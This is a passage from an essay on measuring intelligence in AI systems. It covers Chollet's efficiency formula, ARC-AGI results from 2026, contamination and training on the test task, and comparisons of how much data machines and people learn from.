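which is the share of the solution that the learner had at the start. Experience, E, uses the same scale. At each step of training, we ask how many of the missing bits the new data could supply to a perfect learner in the same state. We add up these amounts and divide by H(S). Information with no bearing on the task adds nothing to P or E, but information that a learner fails to retain counts again the next time it appears. If a fast learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, all hundred count for the slow one, while the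 fast one can sit through the remaining ninety at no cost.

GD, or generalisation difficulty, measures how far the training falls short of what the test will demand:

GD = H(S | F, B) / H(S)

F is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. (Chollet's text describes GD as the share of the solution "explained by" F and B, but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained.) He illustrates the idea with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits both points is "true above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

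An example with invented numbers shows how the terms work together. Two programs learn the same card game and reach the same skill, and the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Program A starts with 600 of those bits because its engineers knew the game. It must learn the other 400, but it forgets half of them the first time and has to relearn those 200, so its experience comes to 600 bits. Program B starts with 200 bits and retains everything it learns, so its experience is 800 bits. Suppose also that F would leave A with 200 bits to find and B with 500.

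| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experience, E | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.17 | 0.50 |

B scores three times as high as A, even though B had more experience. Most of the difference comes from GD, because B had to work out more for itself.

Priors therefore lower a score in two ways. They increase P, and they also limit GD, which can't exceed 1 − P (apart from a small constant), because having F as well as B can only shorten what is left to write. A creature that could do everything perfectly from birth would have a P of 1 and a GD of 0, so its intelligence would be zero, though many people would call it a genius. Chollet accepts this kind of result because he thinks intelligence must involve learning and adaptation.

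### Where the count begins

The formula starts from the learner before training, but it is not obvious when a language model's training begins. Suppose a network has to read the same 500 bits of a 1,000-bit solution a hundred times before it retains any of them. If we start counting before pretraining, those readings are experience, and E is 100 × 0.5, or 50. If we start after pretraining, the same information is a prior, and P is 0.5 regardless of how many readings it took.

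Chollet starts counting a person's experience at birth. He therefore treats evolution's contribution as knowledge a baby already has, regardless of how many generations it took to produce. Counting a machine's experience from before pretraining and a person's from birth includes the repetition in the machine's training but leaves out the repetition in human evolution.

"Efficiency" can thus mean the total resources used to produce a system, which is a fact about its past, or the rate at which it learns from now on, which is a present ability. In the earlier example, the AlphaZero that needed 40,000 games would be far more intelligent than its identical twin that needed 40 million if efficiency means resources used, but the two would be equally intelligent if it means the rate of future learning.

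Much of Chollet's argument depends only on the rate at which a system learns. He objects that a system with "bought" skill may lack any ability to learn something else, which is a complaint about what the finished system can do now. He also suggests turning a video game into a test of intelligence. Developers train a system on the game, and then an examiner gives it altered versions that the developers have never seen and measures how much practice it needs on each. Practice on the original game does not count toward the score.

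He claims that, of two systems with the same skill and similar priors, the one that used less experience is more intelligent. This claim requires the reading on which needing more experience counts against a system's intelligence. In his terminology, the intelligent system is the procedure that generates and trains a network, while the finished network is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. The procedure's slow learning reflects its present ability, because engineers could run it again and it would be just as slow. The network it produces may still learn quickly, just as evolution was slow but produced quick learners.

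This matters more now than in 2019, when a trained network typically played one game and learned nothing new. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns unfamiliar games without training any weights on them. It tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files that it consults later. The model and its files have a state that changes with feedback, so together they fit Chollet's description of an intelligent system. When Patel counts a model's training data against it, he is measuring the procedure that made the model rather than how fast the model itself learns.

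### The ARC puzzles

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet instead built a test meant to hold priors and experience constant. The test, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on grids of colored squares. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line rebounds from a red obstacle. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has three attempts and must get every square right.

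To equalise priors, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only Core Knowledge, which some psychologists believe humans are born with and largely share with other animals. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and do not vanish and that some of them are agents with goals, as well as small numbers and simple geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles therefore contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats. To equalise experience, he made every puzzle unique, provided only a few examples with each, and kept one set secret so that developers couldn't prepare for it.

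These rules limit what a puzzle requires, but a test-taker may already know more than that. Chollet said that systems with more priors than the test assumes should not take it, and that those with fewer are at a disadvantage. He also recognised that a score of right or wrong is a crude measure of efficiency. He thought a better test would let the test-taker keep trying new examples until it had mastered the rule, and would count how much feedback it needed.

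ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to measuring efficiency in learning. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, and the examiners count the actions.

### Results in late 2026

The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in all three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores of 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% in November 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78% on the third version. Systems that run offline on limited hardware have also improved. The best of them scored 24% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025, at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 91.25% a year later.

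On Chollet's terms, the number of actions matters more than the percentage solved. The foundation set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

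The exact margin deserves some caution. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation originally used the second-best person on each level as its baseline, but relaxed this standard because it was so tight that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, says that the foundation also revised five metrics after Astra's launch.

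Astra achieved these results with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and its best score was 99.9%. In the foundation's standard setup, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, its best was 62.7%. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6's score by turning on two similar settings, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with the standard setup. But the human players kept their train of thought between moves, so the setup that preserves reasoning seems closer to their conditions.

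On the rate reading, Astra learned these games from less experience than a typical person who finished them. This doesn't show that it would score higher on the full formula, which also depends on P. Astra brought whatever its training had taught it about puzzles and programming, and the people brought decades of seeing, handling things and perhaps playing video games. Nobody knows how much of either background was relevant. The games are also narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

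The results can also be compared by cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, and its 62.7% run about $26,000. Human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session, or $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses in a session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity, though a model's price covers much more than electricity. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats cost per task as "a key measure of efficiency", but Chollet's formula counts only information. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added. As it stands, the formula does not penalize a learner for spending a week thinking about three examples.

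Much cheaper systems exist, but they score lower. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network, which uses built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. We can't rank these systems against Astra under Chollet's rules, because he compares efficiency only between learners that reach the same level of skill. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of data efficiency if language models are excluded. That is true if efficiency means the resources needed to produce a system, but a language model may still learn the rule of a new puzzle from very few examples.

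### Human priors and human tasks

Core Knowledge is a list of human priors, so human evolution shapes the test's design. A person looking at an ARC grid immediately sees a line bouncing off a block, because her visual system groups neighboring squares of the same color. A program that receives the grid as rows of digits may first have to learn that a square in one row touches the square below it. If the program fails, it may be because it lacks this inherited ability rather than because it learns slowly. Chollet recommends building Core Knowledge into machines for this reason. He also defends using people as the standard and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on a single scale.

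Chollet's defense is that no intelligence, including ours, is general in an absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares this with the human body, which evolved on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but could not survive on Venus. On this view, we can't say which of two learners is more intelligent until somebody has chosen the tasks, and he admits that the choice is subjective.

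Priors are harder to measure. Engineers can copy a model's starting state, even if they can't calculate how much of it bears on a given task, but nobody has a comparable record of what a newborn's brain contains. Chollet says that measuring prior knowledge fully would be impractical, and advises comparing only systems whose priors are similar enough. But judging whether priors are similar requires knowing roughly what they are, and he lists doubts about Core Knowledge among ARC's weaknesses.

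Even with a complete inventory, we would still have to decide what to correct for. Chollet thinks a fair test should equalise inherited knowledge about the world but not inherited strategies for learning, since these are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He concedes that the boundary is fluid. The brain's machinery for navigation, for example, could count as either. If a person learns a maze quickly because of this machinery, we should correct for her head start if the machinery is knowledge, but treat her speed as intelligence if it is a learning strategy. His formula does not draw this distinction, because B includes both the knowledge and the learning procedure, and anything in either that shortens the solution increases P.

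### Slow learners with equal skill

Suppose two surgeons operate equally well and would learn a new technique equally fast, but one trained for four years and the other for eight. A hospital that knew this would have no reason to prefer either. Chollet could still say that the first surgeon had been the more efficient learner, but he would only be describing her training.

A second version of his formula partly answers the objection. It replaces the fixed level of skill with the highest level each learner can reach, so a slow learner that can reach a higher level may outscore a quick one. If both can reach the same level, however, the slow learner still scores lower.

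In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity and not a process. The other doubts that our whole notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This seems about right. An elderly mathematician may take months to learn a new computer system and still prove theorems that her students can't, and few people would call her less intelligent than the student who set up the computer. Chollet could reply that every new theorem is an unfamiliar task, so proving one shows that she generalises well. That is a good reply, but it is based on what she can do now, and it would be just as good if she had been the slowest student in her year.

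## What test scores show when the test-takers were prepared differently

A proof is unusually direct evidence of what a mathematician can do. More often we rely on tests, which sample a few tasks, and we infer the rest. For example, when a law graduate passes the bar exam, we expect her to be able to advise clients, even though the exam doesn't involve any. This is reasonable because many earlier graduates passed the exam and then practised law competently.

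Those graduates had also prepared in similar ways. They had spent years reading and arguing about cases, and had been talking to other people since childhood. In people with that background, the knowledge that earns marks usually comes with the judgment needed to help a client. A language model may have the knowledge without the judgment, because its training included far more legal text than a graduate could read but perhaps very little practice with clients. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, conclude that a bar exam measures something real in people, but that "for AI it measures only performance on the test itself".

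This conclusion is too strong. If models that pass the exam also tend to do legal work well, then for models, too, a pass is evidence of skill at legal work. We can find out whether this is true by giving models legal work, but we can't assume that a correlation found in people also holds for models.

The same problem arises with animals. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) discusses a test in which test-takers see two boards of dots and choose the one with more. Researchers have given it to many species, including humans of different ages. A fairly simple program can also get every answer right by recognising the dots and counting them. An ape with a high score can probably also choose the larger of two piles of fruit, but the program may be able to do nothing except count dots.

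### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. An incompetent system can then pass from memory, so a pass is weaker evidence of competence, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for leaked tasks by testing models from the GPT-3 series and several others on datasets released before and after the models' training data was gathered. After allowing for difficulty, they found that the models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, the models rarely did significantly better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about present abilities, but comparing dates is still useful.

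Another method is to change a test's surface content but keep its structure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did this with classic psychology experiments, including one on conformity, the tendency to go along with other people's answers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed a conformity effect of 46%, which seemed to replicate the human result. When the researchers replaced the surface content, the effect fell to 4%. A real tendency to conform should have survived the change, so the model had probably recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its result.

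Developers try to remove test items from training data, usually by searching for matching strings of words, which misses paraphrased items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for items with the same meaning as test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. It found at least one equivalent for every problem in a set of short Python exercises and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test.

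*Soft Contamination* measured the effect by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The model's score rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. Its score on a related test built from detective stories stayed near 28%. The model had therefore learned something more general than the answers but less general than reasoning about stories. Results differed for other kinds of questions. Training on reworded Python exercises also raised the model's score on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, while training on reworded logic puzzles did not help even on the puzzles' own test.

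### Training on the test task

The model improved on the held-back half of MuSR because it had practised that kind of question, as a pupil does with past papers, not because it recalled the questions themselves. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". The term covers all the ways developers let knowledge of a test shape training without including the test's own items, and they don't consider it malpractice. For example, a developer might add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose whichever of two mixtures of text gives better test scores.

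*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate form of this. The method scores a sample of 10 million documents by their resemblance to test examples, trains a classifier to predict the scores of billions more, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Even these resemble the test examples only moderately, so a search for leaked questions would find few.

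Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how much such practice affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two popular benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' reports began to mention relevant practices around then.

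The newer models did better, but some had also used more computing power in pretraining. To separate the two influences, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in its pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c is the point below which models do no better than guessing, and α measures how fast accuracy rises above that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same computing power. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

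They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from other collections for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had some similar training.

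The researchers also created such a lead on purpose by giving the extra practice to copies of the older models, which they then compared with the originals. In another experiment, they used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. In the usual format for these tests, the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had almost no lead in this format, but gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

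| Comparison | Lead before equal training (points) | Lead after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer over older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
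| Newer over older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

When the researchers gave the models MMLU questions without listed options, the newer models' lead over older models trained with equal computing power shrank to 0.8 points. The newer models therefore did not know noticeably more, but seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence against contamination as the main explanation for their lead, because models that had memorised the answers should have led in both formats.

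After the extra training, models that had used more computing power still scored higher, and the pattern was more regular than before. On MMLU, the equation explained 94% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 99% after it. The extra training therefore removed the newer models' lead, but the test could still be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

The experiment compares models trained with equal computing power. Developers have used much more of it since late 2023, so the results don't show that AI stopped improving then. The newer models' lead was real, so someone who wanted a model to answer multiple-choice questions right away, with no further training, would have been right to choose one of them. But that wouldn't have meant the model knew more or reasoned better.

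Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing models for tests to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think it is equally hopeless to stop developers from preparing models for tests, so they recommend giving all the models the same preparation.

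### Equal preparation on more tests

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this recommendation to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained models, and tested whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without this training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that, on average, two benchmarks ranked the same model higher in 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it.

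Zhang and colleagues call what they measured a model's "potential". This corresponds to present ability if the training procedure counts as part of the system. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work would want to know its potential, while someone who will use the model as it is would want the ordinary score.

The choice of preparation can also affect scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained a small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of mathematics problems. Its later accuracy on one test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They proposed a method that needs almost no outside material. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, then attempts the test questions many times and is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most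 often, right or wrong. This familiarises the model with the test but gives it almost no information about the correct answers.

The researchers applied the method to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to several versions that other teams had trained further in reasoning. In the published results, these versions led the original by 27 points on average. When all the models had the same preparation, the lead almost vanished. So most of the reported improvement came from familiarity with this kind of test, and the original model could already do much of the mathematics.

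Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, could be a form of contamination, so Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half. One group of models, which had trained on answers written by the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage after equal preparation. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. Because equal preparation doesn't always remove a lead, it is a more credible way to find out which leads are real.

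### Predicting errors from training

Knowing how a system was trained can also help an examiner decide where to look for mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from biology in *Embers of Autoregression*. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. They do better on tests of it than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. Language models train mainly to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

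In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The method is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

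How common the task was also mattered. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are more than 100 times as common on the internet as those that shift by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

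An examiner testing whether GPT-4 could decode ciphers might have used only ordinary sentences and the usual shift of 13, and would have overestimated the model's ability. A test designed for people would probably have missed the problem, since a person who can shift letters by 13 can usually shift them by 12. The model's history was useful here because it suggested which questions to ask, and the answers then showed its present ability directly.

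*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of repeating some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, a model released that year with additional training in reasoning. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On some tasks, the difference appeared only in how much o1 wrote before answering. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but it wrote far more intermediate text for the second-letter version.

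Both kinds of training therefore left traces in o1. McCoy and colleagues would expect this, since they think an analysis should consider everything a system's training rewarded, not only next-word prediction. The percentages are now out of date, and GPT-4's failure at simple ciphers is not a good reason to expect a model from late 2026 to fail at them.

The errors in these experiments fitted the models' training history, but the experiments did not test whether changing that history would change the errors. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the pretraining text, so a model that chose the name it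 had seen more often would answer "France".

Chan and colleagues repeatedly tested the models during training and worked out which strategy best predicted their answers. At first the models chose the name they had seen more often. Then they chose by position in the question, such as picking the country named first. Finally, if the training data contained enough examples of the task, they began to compare the countries' areas. They never reached this last stage when the task made up none of the data or only 0.01% of it.

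In ordinary text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. The researchers selected passages so that all countries appeared about equally often, and evened out the practice examples too. The models' preference for familiar names then almost disappeared, and they learned to compare areas sooner, so their original strategy was at least partly an effect of the text. The researchers acknowledge that selecting passages by country also changed the topics covered, for example by replacing American politics with fruit in Madagascar, and that this could have had effects of its own.

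Retraining large models in this way was too expensive, so they examined copies of OLMo-2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Early in training, the largest model also chose the more familiar name, even on most questions that asked for the smaller of two things, where that name is usually wrong. On several tasks it later learned to compare correctly. Two models at different stages can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, and an examiner can tell them apart by asking about pairs in which the less familiar country is larger.

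### Tests that are unfair to machines

Differences in preparation can also make a machine look worse than it is. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers comparing people with machines often fail to distinguish performance from competence, his word for ability. A failure may come from the test conditions. He calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under similar constraints.

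His examples come from image recognition. A program may label a meaningless pattern of stripes as a school bus, which no person would do. But the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the pattern only looks a bit like a school bus. Firestone and a colleague, Zhenglong Zhou, showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label more often than chance, so the program's strange answer was partly a result of the choices it had. This doesn't show that people and programs see alike, since a person can guess a machine's label without seeing the image the way the machine does.

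Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind applied the same reasoning to language in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024). In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are heavy", "holds" has to match "man" and "are" has to match "keys", although other nouns come between them. Earlier research had found that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received no preparation.

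Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, which was much less preparation than the people had received. The models then did consistently better than the people, and also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. When he reanalyzed the human results, he found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them. So the original comparison had largely measured the effect of practice. A few examples could hardly teach so much grammar to a system that didn't already have most of it, and any objection that they taught the models the skill would also apply to the people's practice.

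The form of a question can have a similar effect. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. The model showed an ability to solve analogy problems earlier in training when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to produce one. An examiner who only asked it to produce answers would have concluded that it didn't have the ability yet.

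Wang and Heckel found that models can also be underrated in medicine. They used a benchmark of real clinical cases, in which a model must diagnose a patient from the history, examination and test results. Models that scored poorly at first became about as accurate as doctors after practice with the format, without any separate set of training cases. The poor scores were still relevant to a hospital that intended to use the models without this practice, but they understated how much medicine the models knew.

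### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that a model does more than recall answers comes from questions that had no known answer when it was trained. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this did not necessarily mean AI would make progress in research, because the people who set such problems already know the answers.

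In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December, djbinder (2026) reports that AI, or people with a great deal of help from it, had solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in the previous few months. Only a few years earlier, djbinder notes, people were mocking the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

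Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, but nobody had updated the list. A model might solve such a problem by remembering an obscure paper. This can't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because so many mathematicians had worked on it that someone would have noticed a published proof.

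Models do recall methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", though someone could say that the model had merely combined existing ideas. Sauer says that mathematicians also apply a few tricks again and again, and nobody had seen that this one would solve these two problems.

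Luck is not a good explanation either. Guessing can work on a multiple-choice test, but a long proof has to be correct at every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that most of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through a huge number of cases, since one is enough to refute a general claim. OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

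These successes show that AI can do original mathematics in most of the field's broad areas, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted, and settled special cases of another 27% of the 372. Even a tenth of that success rate would be excellent for a human mathematician. Still, we can't tell from this result what distinguishes the problems the model solved from the rest, and a famous success may make us overestimate the chance of the next one.

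Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. It adds that results differ greatly in importance, so the collection's makers ask mathematicians to grade the problems. It can also be hard to tell whose ability a result shows. When a mathematician works with a model, as Alpöge did, someone has to check the record of their work to see which of them had the decisive idea.

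It is much less clear whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would expect her to be capable of learning accounting or following a complicated argument about history, because in people such abilities tend to go together. Models have had unusually good practice at mathematics, since a computer can often check an answer and training can reward the model for getting it right. Legal advice and business plans are harder to check. So a model could be far better at mathematics than at law, and we could not learn this from its proofs alone.

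There is some evidence that abilities are correlated in models too. Zhang and colleagues found that, after models were prepared equally, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across 24 benchmarks, which included tests of language, science, medicine and mathematics. But they studied models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and trained each model separately for every test. A model that proves theorems and also has to advise a client gets no such separate preparation, so the best way to find out whether it gives good advice is to test its advice.

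## How much more data machines need than people

A model that gives good legal advice will have read far more law than any lawyer. Patel estimated the size of this difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. He assumes a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18. Patel gives the total as 200 million tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model reads. He thinks frontier models, the most capable at any time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

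A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has therefore had 50,000 times as much data as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as much. Patel's phrase "close to a million fold" describes the upper part of this range. According to the LessWrong post that called the driving comparison unfair, the leading open models train on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times as much as the adult in Patel's example.

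*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a paper on a 2023 contest to train models on small amounts of text, reports that large language models are trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child, who can learn a language from 100 million or fewer. This ratio depends on how much text developers choose to use as well as on how efficiently their models learn. If a developer doubles a model's training text for a slight improvement, the ratio doubles too, even though the learning algorithm is the same.

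### Sensory input

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 57 times as much data as a large text corpus contains. The LessWrong post corrects several of his assumptions, since a fibre in the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second rather than 80, the two eyes see much the same things, and text corpora have grown. The post still concludes that by age 12 a child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the largest open corpora contain. Patel gives a far lower estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood.

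| What counts as data | Person | Model | Model's data compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only, to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 times as much |
| All the senses, to adulthood, at 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 100 to 2,000 times as much |
| Signals from the eyes, to age 12, against text | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | One-fifteenth as much |

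The two sensory estimates differ so much because they equate a second of sight with very different numbers of tokens. The post assumes that the eyes take in 12 million bits a second and that a token of text carries about four bits, which works out to three million tokens a second. Patel's figure of 100 billion tokens, spread over 18 years of waking life, comes to only about 260 a second. The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives a good reason to prefer a low figure. Most sensory input is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and attempts to measure the content of an image usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The post's author accepts that the higher estimate makes no allowance for scenes that hardly change.

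Byrnes believes, though he says he didn't double-check, that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. Yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and their general intelligence is no lower.

This is strong evidence that people don't owe their intelligence to the volume of sensory data. It doesn't show that the senses teach us little, because a blind child can learn by touch that objects are solid and stay where she leaves them. Patel also gives no count of the signs a deaf person sees, and a child whose parents sign to her all day may receive as much language as a hearing child. Byrnes points out that anyone who counts what a sighted person sees should also count the images and video that frontier models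 train on.

### Repetition and simulated practice

A data total can count repeated material once or every time it is encountered. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thousand-word article that a model reads ten times, which counts as 1,000 words of text but 10,000 words of exposure. The LessWrong post mentions evidence that reading the same text up to four times helps a model almost as much as reading an equal amount of new text. A model that reads its text four times therefore needs about a quarter as much distinct text, but no less exposure.

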